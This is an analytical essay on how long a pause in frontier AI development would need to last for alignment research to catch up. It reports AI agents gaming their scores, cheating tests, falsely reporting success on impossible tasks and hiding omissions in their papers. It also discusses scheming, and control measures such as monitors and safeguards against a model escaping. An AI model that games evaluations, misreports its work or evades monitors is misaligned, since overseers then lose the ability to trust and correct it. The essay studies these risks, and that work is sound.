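Greenblatt adds that the first systems need not be perfect. If they are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so, their faults should shrink with each generation. He calls this range of starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". As a rough target, he suggests a situation as acceptable as having a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers do the work. He puts the chance that the systems manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%, given a good start and a lead of about a month, but he acknowledges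 that the basin may be hard to reach.

An alignment MVP in Carlsmith's sense does not require full deference, because its safety may still depend on people checking its work. A developer could therefore have a very useful automated researcher well before it met Greenblatt's exit criterion.

### What the systems would have to show

There is no agreement on how trustworthy AI systems must be. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no standard test for deciding whether a system is ready to do alignment research independently. Greenblatt does not know exactly what level of trustworthiness would suffice, but his account implies that systems must at least be capable of open-ended research, report their results honestly, judge their own limits well, and keep their aims stable over long work.

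Developers can test a system's research ability on solved problems that are missing from its training data. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer suggests checking whether AI agents discover the key results of major research fields. Greenblatt would also use unpublished work by groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, since it may resemble the alignment research that is hardest to check. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) propose giving a system the notes and code from partway through a project and comparing its progress with that of human researchers. However, solved problems are a biased sample, because people were able to solve them and recognise the answers. A system could do well on all these tests and still fail where human judgement is poor.

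A developer can test a system's honesty by giving it a task the developer knows is impossible and seeing whether it admits failure. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, cite two such results from early 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A system that did the same in alignment research could report a safety result it had never obtained. But this method works only when the tester already knows the right answer. Greenblatt told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because they lose reward for it. A model trained to pass the honesty test may learn to be honest only about tasks that people can check.

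Developers can test a system's judgement by asking it to forecast events that happened after its training data ends. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the things it rates 80% likely should turn out to be true. Developers can check these forecasts against what happened, but nobody can yet check whether an alignment method will work on a much smarter system. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), argues that AI systems will also face philosophical questions that people cannot answer for them. A system may also fail to use what it knows. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model had not flagged but identified immediately when they asked.

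Greenblatt would accept AI systems whose judgement is only as good as that of thoughtful human experts, even though those experts disagree sharply about AI risk. He thinks mistakes within the range of expert disagreement might make the work, say, five times slower without ruining it. That delay would be much easier to accept during a secure hold than with a rival close behind.

Testing whether AI systems' aims are stable requires a long trial. Suppose the systems will work for five months at 50 times human speed after people defer to them. They would do about 21 years of human work in that time, while a one-month trial would cover about four years of work. The developer would then have to assume that the systems stay aligned for five times as long as it had observed. Checking the trial would be harder than running it, because people might need years to review four years of conceptual research.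 The trial would also have to leave out the most dangerous tasks, such as building a more capable model.

None of these tests can rule out scheming, which Greenblatt thinks would be the main remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead time. He mostly assumes that developers have ruled it out by other means, but today's audits and probes cannot do that.

### The circularity objection

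Developers want AI systems to work out how to align AI and how to tell whether it is aligned. But to trust the answers, developers must first be able to tell that these systems are themselves aligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, points out that in ten years people could not settle whether he or another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, was right, even though both were honest and human. Yudkowsky doubts that people could do better with AI systems, which he compares to aliens who may be lying.

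Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no system is scheming. Some tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging them. Training a system on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The system may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

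Combining correct results can go wrong too. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a new model is scheming or not, and then reads ten papers, each of which is twice as likely to report its result if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to

1 / (1 + 2^10) ≈ 0.1%

If all ten papers rest on the same untested assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at 1/3. AI systems that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

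### Whether developers can break the circle

Carlsmith replies that developers do not need to finish alignment research before they can automate it, just as they would not need to do much physics to build an AI that does physics. He separates empirical alignment research, which people can check with experiments, from conceptual research, which they can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. He would automate the empirical part first and use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual part.

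This is a good reason to think developers can get started. It is a less convincing reason to defer at the end, because Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for an alignment MVP is itself partly conceptual. Somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk, and Bowkis and colleagues think people and AI systems are both likely to get that wrong.

Researchers can test methods for checking AI work on problems with known answers. In one of Carlsmith's examples, physicists who do not know string theory well use AI systems to try to reproduce recent results that the developers have kept out of the training data. In another, experimenters plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people can find them with AI help. If a method works in many fields, researchers have more reason to trust it in alignment.

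The last step is still an extrapolation. Carlsmith would train a system on problems of difficulty level 1, test it on level 2, and use the result to predict its behaviour on level 3, which people cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure whether the prediction is right. Greenblatt suggests making the extrapolation more reliable by weakening the supervision during training and then measuring the results with better supervision. If behaviour hardly gets worse, it probably does not depend much on how well people can check the work. That would be useful evidence, though a system may still behave differently on questions unlike any that people can check.

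Trust can also grow in steps. Developers could defer to AI systems on some tasks while people keep others, such as decisions about strategy, and each generation of systems could help to assess the next. But errors may build up. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60%. Greenblatt's basin could prevent this build-up if each generation corrects the faults of the one before. To do that, a system must recognise faults that it shares, and Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that it can.

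A hold makes the gradual approach more credible because it gives people time to check each step. Greenblatt expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months, and much easier if they have a few years. AI systems need time as well, and Carlsmith argues that restraint matters even if they do most or all of the alignment work.

Automated alignment research may therefore still be possible despite the objection, since developers can begin with work they know how to check and learn from it. But the replies support using AI systems as closely supervised researchers much more strongly than deferring to them fully.

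### Waiting until people understand

A stricter rule would forbid deferring to an AI system until people themselves understand why it is safe. Carlsmith describes a version of this view that compares superintelligence to a rocket, which engineers must understand extremely well because the forces involved are so great. Experiments on current models may not provide enough understanding. Geoffrey Irving, who co-authored the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, has started an organisation called Resolution to work on the theory. Reed, introducing a podcast with Irving, explains that frontier models are less capable than superintelligence, so experiments on them can only approximate it. Resolution will therefore add mathematical models and small experiments designed to capture problems that arise above human level.

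Carlsmith agrees that building a safe superintelligence probably requires deep understanding, but he does not think people need to have it themselves, since AI systems could do the building. People would still have to decide whether to trust those systems, and Carlsmith thinks evidence from behaviour can help a great deal with that decision. Before handing an acquaintance a knife, he can be confident that the man will not stab him, even without a theory of the man's mind. The comparison is weaker for AI, because people have long experience of how other people behave and, as Greenblatt notes, much less experience of how AI systems vary.

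Under the stricter rule, people need not take an AI system's word for anything they cannot follow, but the hold would be longer and perhaps permanent. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a solution for superintelligence may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate. Even if such a solution were correct, it would not end the hold under this rule.

Greenblatt's criterion could end a hold sooner, but his standard depends on how much time is left. He would compare deferring to AI systems with the alternatives, and if time had nearly run out, he thinks it could make sense to defer as a last resort even to systems that are probably scheming. That may be the best choice for a developer with no other options. To keep time pressure from lowering the standard for ending a hold, a regulator who adopted the criterion would have to decide in advance what evidence to require and keep the hold in place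 until the systems met that requirement.

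## Experiments in automating alignment research: is the limit time, computing power or human review?

Developers already use AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, to do research under close monitoring and without deferring to their judgment. Agents read, plan and write code much faster than people, but this doesn't shorten the time an alignment project spends waiting for experiments to run and for people to check the results. Using agents would therefore not necessarily cut a year's hold to a few weeks.

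The length of a hold therefore depends on which part of the research is slowest once agents do the thinking and coding. If the limit is computing power, a developer can shorten the hold by moving chips from capability research to safety research. If it is human review, the developer needs more reviewers, or automated reviewers that people have good reason to trust. If it is serial time, very little can shorten the hold, which must last as long as the longest chain of dependent steps.

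### A worked example

Suppose an alignment project takes 12 months: three of thinking and coding, six of waiting for experiments and three of human review. The table adds one improvement at a time.

| Improvement | Thinking and coding | Experiments | Review | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Agents think and code 30 times as fast | 0.1 | 6 | 3 | 9.1 |
| Experiments also take half as long | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
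| Review is also 10 times as fast | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.4 |

The total is the sum of each part's original time divided by its speed-up. Making a quarter of the work 30 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.3 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents would leave nine months of work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and it means that the parts that speed up least limit how much faster the whole project can go. In the last row, experiments take up almost nine-tenths of the remaining time, so speeding up agents or reviewers further would hardly help.

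Experiment time is partly time spent waiting for chips and partly serial time, when the project runs experiments that must follow one another. Suppose the six months of experiment time include four months of waiting and two of serial time. Four times as many chips would cut the wait to one month and the total to three, which is the halving in the table. No number of chips would cut the total below the two months of serial time.

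### What agents have done in controlled trials

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have published two trials of what they call automated alignment researchers. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set agents to work on training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem imitates people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

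performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75, because it has gained 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents try to train ten known faults out of small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them.

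| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nine, using Claude Opus 4.6 | Five for each fault, using Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Time | 800 agent-hours over five days | Up to 48 hours for each fault |
| Cost | About $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour including training | About $4 per agent-hour to run the agent |
| Human comparison | Two researchers tuned four published methods for seven days | 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to write down an idea |
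| Result | 0.97 for the agents, 0.23 for the people | The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults compared |

The agents' lead over people is probably smaller than these results suggest. In the first trial, the two researchers worked only with existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. In the second, people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this second result as a direct comparison. The highest of many scores is also partly due to luck. If an evaluator measures 150 equally good methods, each with a typical random error of one point, the top one will seem about 2.6 points better than it is.

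Agents can also outperform people without removing most of the fault. On sycophancy, for example, a full team of agents closed 23% of the gap to perfect behaviour in one comparison and 29% in another.

More importantly, the automatic score makes the agents look better because it evaluates each attempt without anyone having to review it. Both trials also used models small enough to train quickly, in under two hours in the first and about 30 minutes in the second. In terms of the worked example, the researchers had already cut the time for review and experiments to almost nothing, so the slow part was thinking and coding, which agents speed up.

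Agents also learn to exploit how they are scored. In the first trial, they noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. They also worked out the correct answers to the test by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted neither trick, and limiting the number of submissions stopped them only when the limit was very low. In the second trial, monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of the cheating made it into the reported results, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

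### Whether the results carried over

The first trial's methods did not always work in new settings. Wen and colleagues had developed them on data about which chatbot answers people prefer. When they tried two of the methods on maths and code, one worked for both and the other only for maths. They tried a third on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of what the model knew, so a better attempt might have worked.

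The second trial had better results. The leading method for each of the ten faults also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the faults in nearly all of the open-ended audits, in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Using a variety of tests seems to have helped, because agents that worked on a single benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

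Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to what developers would want done during a hold. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best one brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent needed only about 2,400 training examples. The result is encouraging evidence that one generation of models can help align the next, but the agent was optimising for the same audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

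Wen and colleagues conclude that on tasks like these, the bottleneck is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without gaming them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents building new benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. The agents were also poor at pinpointing where work had been gamed. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference. Both results make sense if people matter most in choosing what to measure and much less in finding ways to improve the score.

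### How far labour can replace computing power

Thirty times as much research labour is worth a great deal if clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. It is worth little if every idea needs a large training run. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which K is computing power for research, L is labour and γ is the weight on computing power:

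research effort = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With equal weights and a fixed number of chips, 30 times the labour has very different effects at different values of σ:

| σ | Where the value comes from | Gain in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate | About 12 times |
| 1 | The form of Tadepalli's formula | About 5.5 times |
| 0.5 | An illustrative low value | About 1.9 times |
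| 0 | Close to Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate | None |

Whitfill and Wu based both estimates on the same data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much computing power each company used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. When they measured raw computing power, the companies seemed to replace labour with computing power, or the reverse, easily. When they instead counted how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, they estimated that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra experiments.

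The data cannot settle which is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the alternative estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much.

Informed guesses tend to fall in between. In a METR (2026) note, Thomas Kwa guesses that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the company's overall pace of research. Tadepalli's formula gives the same result, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

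These figures are all for capability research, and a hold would change the calculation for alignment research. While the frontier advances, each generation of models needs larger experiments, so a company has to keep adding chips just to run the same number. During a hold, the largest model stays the same size, so every new chip lets the company run more experiments.

Stopping capability research would free many more chips. In the example company that Larsen and Dean use for their cap, only 4% of computing power goes to research that does not advance capability. Moving the 64% used for capability research to this other research would give it 17 times as much computing power. In the worked example, the four months of queueing would shrink to about a week, and the experiments would take little more than the two months that cannot be shortened. But a developer with thousands of AI researchers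 would need some of the freed chips to run them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for running AI researchers and for their experiments as separate possible bottlenecks.

### Whether alignment experiments need frontier models

For known faults, agents can do most of their searching on small models and use the large ones only for a final check. The second trial's main experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion weights, and each run needed one chip. The agents also made progress on all ten faults together when they worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion weights for a week.

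Results from small models can mislead researchers, though. Wen and colleagues found that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, perhaps only because the models were too weak to benefit. A search confined to small models would discard such ideas, and it might keep others that stop working at a larger scale.

Faults that arise during frontier training take more computing power to study. To find out whether a change to reinforcement learning prevents a fault, a developer may have to repeat much of the run, as OpenAI chose to do after its September incident. Moving chips to safety research helps most with this kind of work because researchers can then repeat the run with several different changes at once, although this doesn't make each run shorter.

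### More research than people can check

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a field or topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas and no score to work towards. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in what they checked, but they estimate that checking everything would take them months.

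Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British scientists. Among those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Software companies also face pressure on human review. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity.

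A good benchmark spares reviewers much of this work. Spending an hour on each of the second trial's 1,601 methods would take one person about 40 working weeks, but the benchmark scores showed which few were worth reading. Nobody has a benchmark for whether a body of evidence shows that the next model is safe. A developer could ask an agent to choose the most important papers, but as Bowkis and colleagues point out, people would then be trusting the agent's judgement about what matters. They suggest testing whether agents can condense a large body of research into a few new results that people have time to check, and scoring each summary by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from it.

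Computers can review mathematical proofs much faster than people can. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. Writing the proof in a form that a computer could check, and checking it, took another 17 hours. Mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report later that month, partly to confirm that the formal statement matched the mathematical claim. Some alignment theory could be checked the same way, but most claims about how a model will behave can't be stated as theorems.

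### Errors that reviewers miss

Human review is slow and misses many errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that reviewers find only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters plant in papers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published, peer-reviewed AI papers. More than half were in the mathematics, though others were only slips in the text or cross-references.

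The best AI reviewers now find more planted errors than that. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could raise its score by flagging more passages, whether or not they contained errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran a similar test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers, where the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors and the weakest missed nearly everything.

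Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to miss the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. If each judge misses 30% of errors, nine independent judges would together miss about two errors in 100,000, while two would miss nine in 100. Litvak's combined systems missed seven in 100, which is much closer to the figure for two independent judges.

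The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. This is worrying for alignment research because agents' misconduct often involves leaving out information too. For example, if an agent tries many random starting points and reports only the one with the best result, every sentence in its paper may still be true.

Complete records make such omissions much easier to find. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods behind AI-written papers. They were right 53.7% of the time when they had only the paper, barely better than chance, and 81.5% when they also had records of how the AI had done the work. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution. Their agents had to describe each method before seeing its result, and a monitor rejected any method whose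 code did not match the description. A regulator could require such records from the first day of a hold, which would make review faster and more reliable without adding reviewers.

For now, people still seem to be needed to lead the checking. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 103 teams assessed whether published research could be reproduced. Teams of people succeeded 94% of the time, people with AI assistance 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%. AI assistance therefore did not improve the human teams' success rate, and the unassisted teams also found more coding errors. The figure for AI-led teams may already be out of date because, as Gusev and Bernal Neira argue, a weakness measured in one model does not show that later models will share it.

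### Soares on research that cannot be hurried

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the scarcest resource is serial time. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. A team of 180 people could finish 900 of them in five years, because that work can be divided into five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

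On these numbers, alignment takes at least 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves only 24, which is too few even if the same research completes all 900 of the divisible person-years. Soares therefore rejects the common argument that a project is worthwhile if it advances alignment more than capability. The numbers are invented, but Soares believes that some of the work cannot be sped up by adding people. His examples are general relativity and parts of modern mathematics, where he thinks someone had to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, and later generations sometimes had to grow up with the new concepts before they could improve on them.

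Soares does not apply this to all alignment research. He expects that many people can observe the behaviour of existing models in parallel, which is the kind of work Anthropic's agents did. Theory is more serial because researchers must find the right concepts before they can divide up the rest. A reply to the essay makes the same distinction, arguing that many engineers can work on a problem at once after somebody has worked out how to approach it.

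AI complicates the argument because it may speed up serial thinking. An agent that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would get through 25 years of uninterrupted thought in ten months. This would not speed up steps that depend on long experiments, or on people absorbing one idea before they can judge the next. The speedup also helps only if agents can find new concepts, and the trials give some reason to doubt that they can. In the second trial, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy built on the same published approach. In the first, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few kinds of idea. But when Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods, agents produced them. On open-ended audits, the winning novel method did much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy.

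If Soares is right about theory and AI cannot speed it up, a hold that waits for theory would last decades. Even with a large coalition, Carlsmith is confident only in a much shorter hold.

### Belrose on research without better models

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose draws almost the opposite conclusion from the history of the field. She argues that researchers align AI by trying something, seeing how a model behaves and correcting it. A pause would break this loop by confining them to models they could already align fairly well, which then meant GPT-4 and weaker systems.

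Belrose treats the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and worked on theory, philosophical argument and small experiments. She thinks this work revealed very little about how to align powerful AI and that it spread several misleading ideas. She expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false theories become orthodoxy because there is no new evidence to refute them. She also thinks alignment and capability are almost inseparable, so alignment research may not be able to flourish while capability research is paused.

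The years before 2020 are a poor guide to a hold that begins in 2026. Researchers had almost nothing to experiment on then, but they would now have models that deceive, cheat and break into real systems for reasons nobody fully understands. *We're not ready*, a reply to the same debate, argued that researchers could already learn a huge amount about alignment from the best models of the time. The 2026 trials support this view, since the agents found improved methods on small models that anyone can download. Belrose's confidence that GPT-4 was well aligned also does not extend to models like Mythos 5.

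Belrose's argument gets stronger the longer a hold lasts, because researchers would eventually run out of easier questions about existing models and could not test their predictions about stronger ones. A related problem, according to Chen and colleagues, is that agents have no target when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They suggest training a model to forecast the faults of the next generation from those of earlier ones. During a hold, researchers could test such a forecaster on past generations, but they would need a new model to check its latest forecast.

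Both arguments can be true, but of different kinds of work. A hold gives theorists the time Soares wants for them, while further experiments gradually become less valuable, as Belrose predicts. That favours raising the limit in small steps once experiments on the existing models stop producing surprises, provided the models are safe enough to allow it.

### Which limit applies to which work

The evidence suggests a different limit for each kind of alignment research:

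| Kind of work | Main limit | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Training away known faults that have good tests | Computing power, often in modest amounts | More chips and agents |
| Finding what causes faults in frontier training | Computing power, then the length of each run | Running several versions at once |
| Studying faults that appear only over days or weeks | Serial time | Starting early, and finding short tests that predict long ones |
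| Designing tests and judging the overall risk | Human review | More experts, complete records, and automated reviewers with known error rates |
| Developing new theory | Serial thinking, then review | Faster AI thinking, if people can check the results |
| Studying faults that only stronger models have | No model to study | A small, closely watched increase in capability |

Alignment research may fall furthest behind on faults that take a long time to appear. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training, and that harder faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days. Feedback on capability is easier to get, so the same agents could speed up capability research more than alignment research. The gap could then widen under pacing even as both advance, whereas under a hold alignment research can catch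 up even if it is slow.

A hold would still need enough calendar time. Suppose a fault appears only after agents have been running for three months. Researchers need three months to see it and, after a repair, another three to check that it has gone. If the first repair fails, the hold lasts at least nine months, even if agents spend only the first week fixing every fault that can be tested quickly.

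## Two long international plans: MIRI's halt and AI 2040's gradual rise

Finding faults that take months to appear and developing theory that takes years may require a longer hold than any one company or country could maintain alone. Two groups have proposed international plans on that scale. The plan from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop frontier capability from rising until people know how to align superintelligence, which could take decades. The AI Futures Project's plan would let capability rise under joint American and Chinese control, hold it at the level of top human experts, and then reach superintelligence in about 2040.

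### The MIRI agreement and how it would end

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The reason for the treaty, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

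The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, the individual calculations chips perform. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many, so the limit is well below even the early-2025 frontier. Smaller runs of more than 10^22 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general AI, but people could keep using existing models.

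Scher and colleagues leave the details of the ending open but suggest four conditions:

- Alignment research has become a strong field that has been solving problems successfully for years.
- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls limit the misuse and spread of AI.
- A globally monitored project exists to develop AI with due caution.

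World leaders could also require progress on mass unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems. Under the fourth condition, a single supervised project would go first, so the halt would not end with companies racing again. This makes it closer to a relaxation condition than a termination condition.

The conditions are still too vague to apply because the draft does not specify how many years of success are enough or whose agreement makes a consensus. Finke's treaty design tries to fill this gap. The MIRI draft is much clearer about who decides. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, must agree unanimously to any change, so the halt continues if the evidence is unclear. The head of the treaty's technical body can change the limits immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council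 approves it.

The double veto protects against one government ending the hold too early. It also lets either government prolong the hold for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because it expects to be the weaker partner in the monitored project.

### Why MIRI plans for decades

Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, Scher and colleagues want a treaty that could last for decades but that leaders could end sooner. They don't predict that alignment will take that long. Even if it is solved quickly, they expect governments to need at least several years for the other problems. On this view, Amodei's extra year or two would be far too short.

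MIRI also refuses to count on AI to shorten the wait. Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment for superintelligence, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have to know that the systems were aligned or safely under control. The treaty is therefore meant to stop development before AI can automate AI research.

METR's review of Anthropic's July models suggests that point is much closer now than when Scher and colleagues wrote. They warn that once such systems exist, limiting training is not enough. Governments would also have to control how people use the systems, which requires more invasive inspection.

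How long the halt could last depends heavily on the research ban. The treaty would leave unmonitored any group of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. At half their top speed, 16 of these chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. But if better algorithms cut the operations needed threefold each year, roughly the rate behind Carlsmith's estimates, developers would need 243 times fewer after five years, and the same 16 chips could get the same result in six days. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they see no other way to keep the halt enforceable. They think checking compliance with the ban is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

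They accept that the treaty may fail before its conditions are met. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to choose between letting it reach superintelligence first and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. The halt would then end because of a rival's progress, regardless of how far alignment research had come.

### Learning without a second chance

More time might not be enough to solve alignment. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the main difficulty is that mistakes are lethal. Science often settles on a wrong answer first and corrects it when the evidence becomes impossible to ignore. For example, scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun goes around the Earth, and gave this up only after Galileo's telescope showed moons going around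 Jupiter. With superintelligence, the evidence that a theory of alignment was wrong could be a system that kills everyone.

The essay concludes that people could probably solve alignment in a hundred years with unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong answer if they had three hundred years and no chance to see what happens when AI becomes radically smarter.

If this is right, an exit test based on trial and error works only while people can survive the errors. Suppose governments raise the limit ten times without a catastrophe. Even if every step is equally dangerous, the chance of catastrophe at the next step could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. In practice the next step is probably more dangerous, because it leads to a more capable system. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that, in regulation, assessors have to estimate the risk in advance where a single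 failure is irreversible.

The argument also poses a problem for MIRI's own exit conditions. A consensus among experts can be wrong, as it was about the Sun, and a long halt gives a wrong theory time to become orthodoxy, as Belrose fears. A years-long record of success would come entirely from systems too weak to cause the disaster. A better condition might require the theory to make surprising, correct predictions about models that researchers have not yet examined. Even that would leave some uncertainty about a much smarter system.

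The astronomy example still gives some reason for hope. Galileo corrected the old theory with a better instrument, not a dangerous experiment, and better tools for inspecting models might likewise expose a false theory of alignment. People can also survive the failures of weaker systems and learn from them. For example, Anthropic changed its account of Mythos 5 after studying the model's attacks on real systems more closely.

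Researchers can learn most of what they need from weaker AI if superintelligence fails in similar ways. But the worst failures may appear only once a system could overpower the people overseeing it, and earlier trials would not reveal them. In that case, an exit rule could still use trial and error for the early steps, but it would need a stricter standard for the step to superintelligence.

### AI 2040's rising ceiling

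Plan A has separate standards of this kind. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, presents the plan as a year-by-year scenario, intended as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

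Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed some text to the scenario, gives most of the schedule. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that the schedule begins with a pause.

| Period | Permitted capability | What the next step requires |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | No new training | The two countries can inspect each other's data centres, and companies share their research |
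| Early 2030s | A ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate | People can contain each new system even if it is misaligned |
| Mid-2030s | Top human experts, with the ceiling held there | People are very certain that the systems are fully aligned |
| About 2040 | AI systems take final control of nuclear weapons and similar dangers, while people still make policy | An alignment method that provably works for superintelligence |
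| After that | Superintelligence | |

The first pause thus ends when governments can check on each other, before anyone has solved alignment. While the ceiling rises, the safety case rests mainly on control. Developers keep the systems in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the guarded systems do and report suspicious actions to people. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned models under extreme security and check that they cannot escape.

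Astral Codex Ten accepts that such controls would not hold a superintelligence, so the plan caps AI capability at the level of top experts. Systems at that level then do alignment research, first to make themselves trustworthy enough to do the rest. Plan A therefore relies on the kind of deference that MIRI rejects, and the circularity objection applies to it. Its final standard is also no more precise than the one in MIRI's draft, since it gives no test for being very certain.

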